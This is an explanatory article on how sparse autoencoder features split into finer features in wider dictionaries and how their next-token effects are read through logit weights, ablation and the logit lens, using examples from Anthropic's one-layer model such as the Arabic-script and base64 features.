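# How a feature's next-token predictions change when a sparse autoencoder splits it into finer features

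## What are sparse autoencoder features, and what does it mean for one to split?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that breaks the internal activations of a language model into a sum of a few learned directions, called features. One feature might be active on text in Arabic script, another on DNA sequences. Whoever trains the SAE chooses how many features it has, and a general feature in a small SAE may split into several more specific features in a larger SAE for the same model. For example, a small SAE may have one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, while a larger SAE has several, each active on a particular kind of base64. Features also influence which word the model predicts next, and the specific features tend to favour a narrower set of next words than the general one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported both effects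 in a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

### From activations to a next token

A language model reads text as tokens: words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To get there it first computes one score per token, the logit $z_k$, and then applies a function called softmax:

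$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the next-token probabilities. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding 3 to a single token's logit multiplies that token's odds by about 20.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which build up their logits in a running vector called the residual stream. There is one such vector for each token position, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ performs the update

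$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary token, to produce the list of logits.

The main examples come from the MLP. A plain MLP multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, sets the negative entries to zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron.

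### Why not just read the neurons?

Neurons are poor units to interpret because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Toy Models of Superposition* and demonstrated it in small networks. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can represent extra features by letting their directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature slightly changes what is read along overlapping directions.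 Interference seldom does much harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the networks stored only the two most important. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, in overlapping directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example. One number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two features that are each either 0 or 1. It is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each is on for 1% of inputs, independently, that happens once in 10,000 inputs.

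Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that two perpendicular features rotated 45° from the neuron axes will each activate both neurons, even though the features do not overlap. Under either superposition or rotation, the meaningful directions do not line up with individual neurons, so researchers have to search for them.

### The sparse autoencoder

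An SAE looks for them by trying to rebuild activations out of a small number of parts. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector of activations at one token, for instance the values of all the neurons in an MLP. The SAE approximates it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset (the bias), $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is that feature's activation, which is zero when the feature is off. The decoder directions are the same for every input. The activations come from the encoder, a matrix followed by a ReLU:

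$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

The encoder weights therefore determine when a feature fires, and the decoder direction determines what it then contributes. The two are separate sets of numbers and can differ a good deal. Neel Nanda, who replicated the method on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights (1 would mean they point the same way).

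Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over a large set of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and so pushes most features to zero on any given token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Without the penalty, an SAE with 4,096 features and 512 neurons to explain could combine its features in infinitely many ways to give the same vector, so the problem would have no useful answer. Requiring nearly all features to be off narrows the choice. The decoder directions must also have length one. Otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving its activations and doubling the length of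 its decoder directions.

Later designs change parts of this recipe. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a TopK SAE, which drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activations on its own.

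No term in the standard loss involves the model's output logits or the token that actually comes next. An SAE could therefore, in principle, learn patterns that are present in the text, and hence in the activations, but that the model never uses. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of their transformer's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the scrambled model's activations. They still got features, many of which each fired on one particular token. They then had Anthropic's language model Claude judge, from a written description of when a feature fires, whether the feature should promote given tokens. Claude was right 74% of the time for features from the trained transformer, but did no better than the 50% expected from guessing for features from the scrambled one.

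So what a feature does to the model's predictions is a separate fact, which someone has to go and find out. That makes it valuable as evidence: if a feature that fires on Arabic script also turns out to raise the logits of Arabic characters, the SAE's training objective did not put that agreement there. (There are exceptions to the rule. Shi and colleagues describe "end-to-end" SAEs, whose training loss measures how far the model's output distribution moves when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.)

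### Splitting, parents and children

An SAE's features together make up its dictionary, and the number of features is the dictionary's width. Researchers choose the width, so it is little evidence of how many features the model itself has. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features in the widest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

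Feature splitting occurs when several more specific features in a wider dictionary replace a single feature in a narrow one. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a feature for punctuation marks splits into separate features for full stops, question marks and commas. The wider dictionary may then have no general punctuation feature. In that case, the general feature's decoder direction remains only as a component of the specific features' directions, since a comma is also a punctuation mark. By this definition, the new features need not match finer units inside the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes the extreme case, a dictionary so wide that it memorises the data by giving every training example its own feature.

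We call the general feature the parent and the specific ones its children. The parent belongs to a narrower dictionary, and its children belong to a wider dictionary for the same activations. The two dictionaries come from separate training runs, so the parent does not literally divide. Neither contains any information about the other, so researchers match parents with children afterwards by comparing when the features fire or which way they point.

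Bricken and colleagues matched features across dictionaries using a "masked" cosine similarity between their activations, which counts only the tokens where a chosen one of the two features fires. The mask matters when a child fires much less often than its parent. Suppose a parent fires on 100 tokens and a child on 4 of those 100, always at the same strength. Their cosine similarity across the whole text is 0.2, because the parent is usually active alone, but on the 4 tokens where the child fires it is 1. Bricken and colleagues computed the masked similarity twice for each pair, once on each feature's active tokens, and kept the larger value. They linked the pair if that value exceeded about 0.4. They chose this threshold partly to keep the resulting graph small enough to look at, so which features count as a parent's children depends somewhat on that choice. The links did not form a tree,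 because features from one dictionary could both split and merge in the next.

Some papers use "parent" differently. Bussmann and colleagues use it to mean a broader concept. "Punctuation mark" is the parent of "comma", for example, because every comma is a punctuation mark. The same dictionary can contain features for both.

### The one-layer model and its dictionaries

The best-documented cases of splitting come from the 2023 Anthropic experiment, which studied a one-layer transformer. The transformer had one attention block, one MLP block with 512 ReLU neurons, and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and then recorded the MLP's neuron values on text from the same collection, each recording being a vector of 512 numbers. They trained each SAE on about 8 billion of these vectors.

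They trained SAEs of many widths. The ones that matter most here share the same $\lambda$ and differ in size:

| Dictionary | Features | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A/0 | 512 | 1 |
| A/1 | 4,096 | 8 |
| A/2 | 16,384 | 32 |
| A/5 | 131,072 | 256 |

In a label such as A/1/2357, the letter identifies the transformer, the first number identifies the SAE training run, and the second identifies the feature within that run. Transformer B was trained in the same way as A from a different random starting point, to see whether the same features would appear again. Feature numbers don't correspond across runs, so A/0/45 and A/1/45 are unrelated. Base64 is the clearest example of splitting, with one feature in A/0, three in A/1 and many more in A/2.

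Even the narrowest dictionary in this series has as many features as the MLP has neurons, and the wider ones are not fully used. Of the 4,096 features in A/1, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The authors left both groups out of their analysis. They also measured how much of the MLP's effect the dictionaries capture by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. With A/1 the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and with A/5 it kept 94.5%. Those percentages probably overstate how well the SAEs capture the MLP, because the baseline is a model with its MLP switched off. The authors mention that a transformer with a much smaller MLP, trained from scratch, can score similarly well.

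Using a model this small makes a feature's effect on predictions easier to study. After the MLP, there are only fixed matrix multiplications and a normalisation between a feature and the logits. A feature's effect on each token's logit is therefore nearly proportional to its activation, and one can compute the constant of proportionality, the logit weight, from the model's weights. Bricken and colleagues used logit weights to show that A/0/341, a feature active on the word "the" in mathematical writing, favours general mathematical nouns, and to compare it with the more specialised features it splits into. They acknowledged that such a linear model might be a poor guide to deeper ones. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAEs take their input from the residual stream halfway through the model, so half the layers still process a feature's contribution before it reaches the logits.

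## How are a feature's predictions read from the model's weights?

In the one-layer model, a feature's logit weights can be computed without any text. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrices between the MLP and the logits gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. Interpreting a feature from these numbers is called logit attribution.

### Following one feature to the output

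Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the algebra behind this, which they call path expansion, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The final residual vector is the sum of what each part of the transformer added to it, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding the products. The logits of a one-layer model are therefore the sum of contributions from the current token's embedding (the vector that first represents it), attention and the MLP. An SAE further splits the MLP's contribution into one contribution per feature, plus the bias and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

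The same holds for the last MLP of any transformer, because no later layer processes what it adds. The one remaining obstacle is layer norm, the normalisation that the model applies to the residual vector $\mathbf{r}$ just before the unembedding:

$$\text{LN}(\mathbf{r}) = \gamma \odot \frac{\mathbf{r} - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $\mathbf{r}$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Subtracting the mean is linear, as Elhage and colleagues note, since it only removes one fixed direction from the space. The constant $\beta$ is the same whether or not the feature is on. Dividing by $\sigma$ is harder to handle, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, and so on everything else the model has computed at that token. Bricken and colleagues replace this division with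 a fixed scaling.

With that approximation, a feature with activation 1 reaches the logits in four steps:

1. The MLP's output matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ turns the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, which is 512 numbers long, into the 128 numbers that the feature adds to the residual stream.
2. A projection $\Pi$ subtracts the mean of those 128 numbers.
3. A diagonal matrix $L$ multiplies each of them by a fixed number, which stands in for $\gamma/\sigma$.
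4. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ takes the dot product of the result with each vocabulary token's row.

As a single product, to be read from right to left, this is

$$\mathbf{v}_i = W_U \, L \, \Pi \, W_{\text{down}} \, \mathbf{d}_i$$

The entry $v_{ik}$ is the logit weight of feature $i$ for token $k$. When the feature has activation $f_i$, it adds $f_i v_{ik}$ to that token's logit.

Suppose the residual stream has only three entries and one unit of a feature adds (3, 1, −1) to it. The mean is 1, and subtracting it leaves (2, 0, −2). If the fixed scaling halves every entry, the result is (1, 0, −1). A token whose unembedding row is (1, 0, −1) gets a logit weight of 2. A token with the row (1, 1, 0.5) gets 0.5, and one with the row (0.5, 2, 0.2) gets 0.3.

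Using a fixed $\sigma$ can make a feature's logit weights too large or too small, but it doesn't change their order in such a list. At any one token position, $\sigma$ is the same for the whole vocabulary, so a wrong value scales all the weights by the same factor.

Multiplying by $W_{\text{down}}$, by contrast, permanently loses information. The matrix maps 512 dimensions to 128, so at least 384 dimensions of the MLP's activation space have no effect on the logits. Two features can therefore have different decoder directions but identical logit weights. The SAE's training loss counts reconstruction errors in all 512 dimensions, so a distinction between features can lower the loss even if it doesn't affect the output.

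### Why the median token sits at zero

The three tokens in the small example have raw weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.3. Weights of 102, 100.5 and 100.3 would have exactly the same effect on the model's predictions, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The raw weights therefore have no natural zero. Bricken and colleagues set one by shifting each feature's weights so that their median is zero, which turns the example's weights into 1.5, 0 and −0.2. This is sensible if a feature has little effect on most of the vocabulary, since the unaffected tokens end up near zero and the promoted ones stand out.

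A positive logit weight still doesn't guarantee that a token becomes more likely. Differentiating the softmax shows what decides it:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial f_i} = p_k\Big(v_{ik} - \sum_j p_j v_{ij}\Big)$$

The sum is the average of the feature's logit weights, with each token counted in proportion to its current probability. A token becomes more likely only if its weight is above that average. If most of the probability is on tokens with weights around 2, turning the feature up will make a token with a weight of 1 less likely, even though that weight is positive and well above the median.

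### From logit weights to probabilities

If a feature has activation 2 and its logit weight for a token is 1.5, the feature adds 3 to the token's logit. This multiplies the token's odds by $e^3$, or about 20. A token with a probability of 0.1% without the feature would rise to about 2%, and one at 50% would rise to about 95%.

These figures assume that the feature leaves all the other logits unchanged. Real features usually promote many tokens at once, so each token gains less probability than it would alone. If 100 tokens each start at 0.1% and the feature adds 3 to all of their logits, each rises to about 0.7%, instead of the 2% it would reach alone.

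Because the logit sits in an exponent, a feature's effect on relative odds grows exponentially with its activation. Doubling the activation squares the factor by which the odds change. The table follows the same token, with logit weight 1.5 and a starting probability of 0.1%:

| Activation | Added to the logit | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 2% |
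| 4 | 6 | 403 | 29% |
| 6 | 9 | 8,103 | 89% |

So a feature's strongest activations affect the model's output far more than its weak ones, and a list of promoted tokens mostly describes what happens when the feature activates strongly.

### The logit lens

Many SAEs rebuild the residual stream itself rather than the neurons of an MLP. Their decoder directions already live in the space that the unembedding matrix reads from, so the MLP's output matrix drops out of the product. What remains, if one also leaves out the normalisation, is

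$$\mathbf{v}_i \approx W_U \, \mathbf{d}_i$$

This shortcut comes from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The post took the residual vector from the middle of a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and applied the final output step to it directly, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting guesses often made sense. For the phrase "GPT-3, an autoregressive", the top guess after the letters "aut" was "oreceptor" in the middle layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. The method may work because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the model tends to keep the same coordinates from one layer to the next.

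Nostalgebraist warned that the logit lens shows only some of the information in an activation, and in some models it shows very little until the late layers. On a test passage in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

To apply the lens to a feature, one replaces the whole residual vector with the feature's decoder direction. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes pages on individual SAE features, shows the results as lists of the most promoted and most suppressed tokens. One feature, labeled "Base64 encoding and byte arrays", has logit weights of 1.05 for "byte", 0.96 for "byte" with a space in front, 0.88 for "Bytes" with a space in front, and 0.87 for "NSData", the name of a programming class for raw data. The third-highest token, at 0.90, is an Arabic word with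 no evident connection to bytes. The suppressed tokens, which include "âge" and "utrients", have no obvious theme either. Readers usually have to interpret such lists by looking for what most of the top tokens share and tolerating a few that don't fit.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write a description of each feature from its 50 most promoted and 50 most suppressed tokens. Their formula applies layer norm to the decoder direction itself, which puts every feature on the same scale. The resulting numbers therefore rank the tokens but don't show how much each token's logit changes per unit of activation.

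Researchers tested whether the descriptions matched the feature's effect on output by turning the feature up while the model continued prompts such as "I think". They repeated this with two random features, then had a judge model choose which of the three sets of texts matched the description. For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, the judge chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It chose correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions that a model had written from the texts on which the feature fires. The advantage is modest, and it is averaged over features from every layer, including early features whose contribution many later layers still process.

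In one of their examples, a feature fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but the tokens it promotes concern war. Together, these facts suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would suggest alone.

### The Arabic script feature

Bricken and colleagues gave the fullest demonstration of logit weights with A/1/3450, a feature that fires on Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The weak activations on other tokens matter fairly little, because the feature's effect on a token's odds grows exponentially with its activation. For a token with a logit weight of 1.5, an activation of 0.2 multiplies the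 odds by only 1.35, while an activation of 5 multiplies them by about 1,800.

A histogram of the feature's logit weights has a large mode at zero, which contains nearly the whole vocabulary, and a much smaller one far to the right. The authors attribute the scatter around zero to interference. The small mode consists of Arabic characters and tokens that help to spell them. Two prominent tokens in it, \xd8 and \xd9, each stand for a single byte. The tokeniser splits many Arabic characters into two bytes, so ث becomes \xd8 followed by \xab. The feature typically fires on the last token of such a character, and the next character often begins with \xd8 or \xd9.

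The second mode would have been very hard to find by looking at neurons. The neuron that best matches the feature's activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and many of its top logit weights are for Russian and Korean tokens. Its weights for Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on the whole, and some are negative.

The authors say they picked this feature and three others because they are easy to check. Even among these four, the histogram doesn't always separate promoted tokens from ignored ones so clearly. A base64 feature in the same dictionary, A/1/2357, also has a second mode, but the boundary between the two groups is gradual. The authors' explanation is that a token either belongs to Arabic script or doesn't, whereas almost any run of English letters can appear in base64. The token "fr" can be part of a base64 string but is also a common abbreviation for French,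 so the model may already give it a fair probability for other reasons and therefore raise it less.

Up to this point the evidence about A/1/3450 comes entirely from multiplying matrices. To check it against what the model does on real text, the authors ablated the feature. They ran the model up to the MLP, computed the feature's activation on every token of the passage, subtracted its contribution from the neuron values, and let the model finish:

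$$\mathbf{x} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The rest of the activations stay in place, including the part that the SAE can't reconstruct, so any change in the predictions is due to this one feature. In a short passage where the feature was active on every token, removing it made the model worse at predicting all of the Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop. In the other passages shown, too, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. We would expect this from the softmax formula, since punctuation with a weight near zero becomes less likely when the feature raises the logits of other tokens. The effects were in the same direction but smaller in passages where the feature was about half as active.

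The authors also tried the reverse of ablation. They gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and held A/1/3450 at the highest value they had observed for it while the model generated more text. The output switched to Arabic script. Pinning a feature in this way tests what it does in a context where it would never fire by itself, which ablation can't do. It is also an extreme test, because the activation is at its maximum on every token, and at that level the exponential makes even a modest logit weight overwhelming.

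### Could the weights overstate a feature's effect?

Bricken and colleagues list three ways logit weights could overstate a feature's influence. The weights might be so small that they barely change the output, even after being multiplied by the activation. The feature might fire only where other features have made the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely. A one-in-a-billion token, for example, is still negligible after its odds increase twentyfold. Finally, the fixed scaling might be a poor approximation of the real layer norm.

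The authors address all three problems with the ablation, which uses the feature's actual activations, leaves the competing features on, and runs the true layer norm. Since the results agreed with the logit weights, they concluded that none of the three problems arises in practice. That seems right for A/1/3450, but the evidence is weaker for the other features. Readers can check the published ablations for all of them, but the authors don't report how closely logit weights and ablation effects agree across the dictionary.

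The worry about layer norm deserves more attention, because later measurements show that the error can be large. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be what one component adds to the final residual vector $\mathbf{r}$. Leaving aside the constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and with means already subtracted, removing $\mathbf{c}$ changes the normalised vector by

$$\frac{\mathbf{r}}{\sigma(\mathbf{r})} - \frac{\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{c}}{\sigma(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{c})} = \frac{\mathbf{c}}{\sigma(\mathbf{r})} + (\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{c})\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(\mathbf{r})} - \frac{1}{\sigma(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{c})}\right)$$

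Logit attribution keeps the term with $\mathbf{c}$ alone and drops the rest. The dropped part arises because a component also changes $\sigma$, which rescales all the other components' contributions and makes the whole next-token distribution sharper or flatter. The size of this effect depends on whether $\mathbf{c}$ points along the rest of the residual vector. The effect can matter even when $\mathbf{c}$ is small, because a small component in that direction changes $\sigma$ in proportion to its size.

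Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. They calculated the effect of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) on the logit of the correct next token, once exactly and once with $\sigma$ held fixed. On average the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Their approximation was more careful than the one behind logit weights, since it used the value of $\sigma$ that the model had computed for the text. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing its layer norms, one at a time, with versions that divide by a constant. This reduced the error to 0%, as the algebra requires. A control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its layer norms had an error of 58%.

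This result makes it risky to rely on the size of a logit weight without checking it with an ablation, but the 49% figure can't be applied directly to SAE features. It comes from attention heads, and the comparison used raw logits, so part of the discrepancy could be a shift common to all tokens, which softmax would cancel.

The same experiments also found three neurons in the final MLP of GPT-2 Medium whose logit weights would understate their effect on predictions. These neurons write strongly to the residual stream but add about the same amount to every logit, so their logit weights would all be close to zero after the shift to a median of zero. When Baroni and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average value, the model's predictions got worse, but the same replacement had no effect in the version without layer norm. The neurons apparently work by changing $\sigma$,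 which regulates how confident the model is, and this effect can't be seen in a list of promoted tokens.

### Can a description predict the promoted tokens?

The tokens that A/1/3450 promotes closely match what it fires on, but it is a single, hand-picked feature. For evidence from the whole dictionary, Bricken and colleagues had Claude judge from a written explanation which tokens a feature should promote. Claude had written each explanation itself from 49 samples of text, most of them showing where the feature fires. The test used 100 tokens per feature, half with high logit weights for that feature and half drawn at random from the vocabulary.

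Claude averaged 58% on the transformer's neurons under the same procedure, compared with 74% on the SAE's features. The medians are further apart, at 53% for neurons and 74% for features, so Claude did hardly better than guessing on a typical neuron. This is decent evidence that the match between firing and promoting is a general property of the features.

The test is not fully independent, because Claude could also see the feature's most promoted and most suppressed tokens when it wrote the explanations. The later quiz left out the ten most promoted tokens and used roughly the 10th to the 60th, but a description that draws on the top ten will still help with the next fifty. Claude had the same help with the neurons, so the gap between 74% for features and 58% for neurons is still informative. However, the 74% alone doesn't measure how well one could predict a feature's output from the text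 it fires on.

The choice of tokens also lowers the scores of narrow features. If a feature promotes only five tokens, all five are among those held back, and the feature hardly affects the supposedly promoted tokens in the quiz. Even with a perfect explanation, the score could then be little better than chance. Wider dictionaries tend to contain narrower features, so a lower score for a wider dictionary would not show that its features are harder to interpret.

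### What a feature contributes on a given text

Logit weights describe the model and are the same for every text. To say what a feature contributed at a particular point in a passage, Bricken and colleagues use a different quantity, the attribution score. They multiply the feature's activation on token $t_j$ by its logit weight for the token that comes next in the passage:

$$a_{ij} = f_i(t_j)\, v_{i,\,t_{j+1}}$$

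If a feature's activation is 2 and its logit weight for the next token is 1.5, the score is 3. If the logit weight is −0.2 instead, the score is −0.4. Where the feature is inactive, the score is zero. A large logit weight for a token that never follows when the feature is active doesn't affect the scores. This is an advantage, because most of a feature's logit weights are for tokens that had no chance of appearing, and those weights may never have needed to be accurate.

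The score still only approximates how much the feature helps the model, because it leaves out the denominators of the softmax and the layer norm. The softmax denominator alone can make a large difference. Suppose again that the score is 3 for the correct next token and all other logits are unchanged. If the token's probability was 0.1% without the feature, it rises to 2%, and its natural logarithm, which language models are trained to increase, goes up by 2.98. If the probability was already 90%, it rises to 99.5%, and the logarithm goes up by only 0.1. Ablating the feature would capture this difference, but ablating every feature at every token would have taken a lot of compute, so the authors used the product instead.

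## What happens to the predicted tokens when a feature splits?

When a feature splits, its children usually promote tokens that fit a narrower topic or context. Sometimes the parent and children promote almost the same tokens and differ mainly in when they fire. The published evidence consists of a few chosen examples, and the best come from the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied.

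### "The" in mathematical writing

The word "the" reveals little about what comes next, except that it is probably a noun or an adjective. The topic of the text reveals much more. For A/0/341, the general feature for "the" in mathematical prose, Bricken and colleagues found relatives for particular fields in the 16,384-feature dictionary:

| Feature | Where it fires | Some tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
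| A/0/341 | "the" in mathematical prose | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | "the" in machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | "the" in abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| A/2/2609 | "the" in gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

All four features promote nouns that can follow "the", so the grammar stays the same and only the topic narrows. The word "theorem" can appear in almost any mathematical text, while "subgroup" is a term from algebra and "Lagrangian" is mostly used in physics.

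The promoted tokens also help explain when the general feature fires. A/0/341 is most active on "the", but it also fires on words such as "special" and "this". Because these words also come before nouns, this pattern fits a feature that predicts mathematical noun phrases better than one that detects the word "the". The feature also promotes some adjectives, such as "latter". "Towards Monosemanticity" describes this as interpreting a feature by its action as well as its input, and notes that the approach suits one-layer models particularly well, where the only MLP is also the last one.

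The examples show that the finer features predict tokens from narrower topics, but not that each feature promotes fewer tokens. The paper quotes only two or three words for each finer feature, without their logit weights. The machine learning feature might still promote "theorem", which machine learning papers also use, or it might promote as many tokens as A/0/341 does, but different ones. Settling this would require comparing the full lists of promoted tokens.

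### Splitting by context and splitting by token

Features like these fire on a particular token, but only in a particular kind of text. Bricken and colleagues call them token-in-context features and were surprised by how many they found. Another one fires on "<" in HTML. In A/4, a dictionary wider than A/2, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts.

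Token-in-context features often emerge when a wider dictionary splits a feature from a narrower one. The original feature may represent a token in all contexts and split by context, or represent all the tokens in one context and split by token.

The features for single tokens were puzzling at first. One of them fires on " P", with a leading space, at the start of words such as " Pattern", which the tokeniser cuts into " P" and "attern". It seems to fire on every instance of that token. Such a feature can only promote one fixed list of continuations, whatever the text is about. The model doesn't need an MLP for that, because the embedding of " P" also reaches the logits directly and could favour the same continuations.

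In wider dictionaries, many " P" features replace the single one, and they fire in different contexts and have different effects on the logits. The authors concluded that the model had learned many " P" features all along, and that the narrow dictionary had too few features to tell them apart. This seems plausible, since the model would need the MLP to predict the rest of a word from its first letter and its context. However, the authors found the finer " P" features by looking for them, not with the similarity measure they used for the mathematical family, so the evidence linking parent and children is weaker here.

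The most specific token-in-context features predict only one token, because the context leaves only one likely option. For example, A/2/12310 predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", though the paper doesn't trace this feature to a parent.

### Base64, where the predictions hardly change

The base64 feature splits into features for different tokens within the same context. A/0/45 seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In A/1, three features together cover the same tokens. A/1/2357 fires mostly on letters, A/1/2364 fires mostly on digits, and A/1/1544 fires in a less obvious pattern. All three promote plausible pieces of base64, such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp".

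The letter feature and the digit feature have largely the same logit weights, except that the digit feature gives much lower weights to digits. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so "Bq89mp" becomes "Bq", "89" and "mp". Even in a perfectly random string, if the current token is the single digit "8", the next character can't be another digit, because the tokeniser would have joined the two.

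A rough calculation shows that this changes the other tokens' probabilities only slightly. Base64 uses 64 characters, ten of which are digits. In a random string, each character has a 1/64 probability of coming next. Ruling out the digits raises this to 1/54 for each remaining character, an increase of about 19%. Lowering the digits' logits is enough to cause this increase, because the softmax redistributes their probability among the other characters. The two features' lists can therefore look identical at the top, and only the weights for digits differ.

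The parent, A/0/45, can't produce this difference by itself because it has only one list of logit weights, which it applies after both letters and digits. A stronger activation scales the whole list up, but it can't lower the logits for digits without changing those for letters.

The third feature, A/1/1544, responds particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. This led the authors to suspect that the feature fires on base64 strings that encode ASCII text, meaning ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation. To check, they decoded the strings on which each of the three features fires most strongly. Only the strings for A/1/1544 contained stretches of readable text.

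This is a difference in when the feature fires. *Towards Monosemanticity* doesn't point to any tokens that A/1/1544 promotes and the other two don't, although the encoding makes such tokens possible. Base64 packs three bytes (24 bits) into four characters of six bits each, and every ASCII byte starts with a 0 bit. The first character in each group of four must therefore be one of A to Z or a to f, which is half of the base64 alphabet. A model could use this to improve its predictions, but it would need to track where each group begins, and it is unclear whether a one-layer model does.

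In Hebrew text, a similar division by token changes the predictions completely. Like Arabic characters, many Hebrew ones take up two tokens, and the first is usually \xd7. A/1/416 fires on Hebrew text and promotes Hebrew characters and the bytes that begin them. A/1/1016 fires on \xd7 and promotes the bytes that can finish the character. Both features are in A/1, and the authors don't link them to a common parent, so this isn't a documented split, but it suggests why the base64 features differ so little. The token after \xd7 has to complete a character, whereas nearly anything can follow a digit in base64.

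### A graph rather than a tree

The word "splitting" suggests a family tree in which every child has one parent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it in roughly this way. If $\theta$ is the broad feature and $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$ are the specific ones, then

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

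In words, the children together cover everything the parent covers and hardly overlap with one another. The base64 features seem to meet the first condition. The second is doubtful because the split separates letters from digits and also separates kinds of encoded content. For example, a letter in a string that encodes English text fits the descriptions of both A/1/2357 and A/1/1544.

The mathematical family is even less tree-like. Bricken and colleagues began with three features in A/0 for tokens in technical writing, which both split and merged in the larger dictionaries. The larger dictionaries also separated "the" from "a", because slightly different noun phrases follow the two articles.

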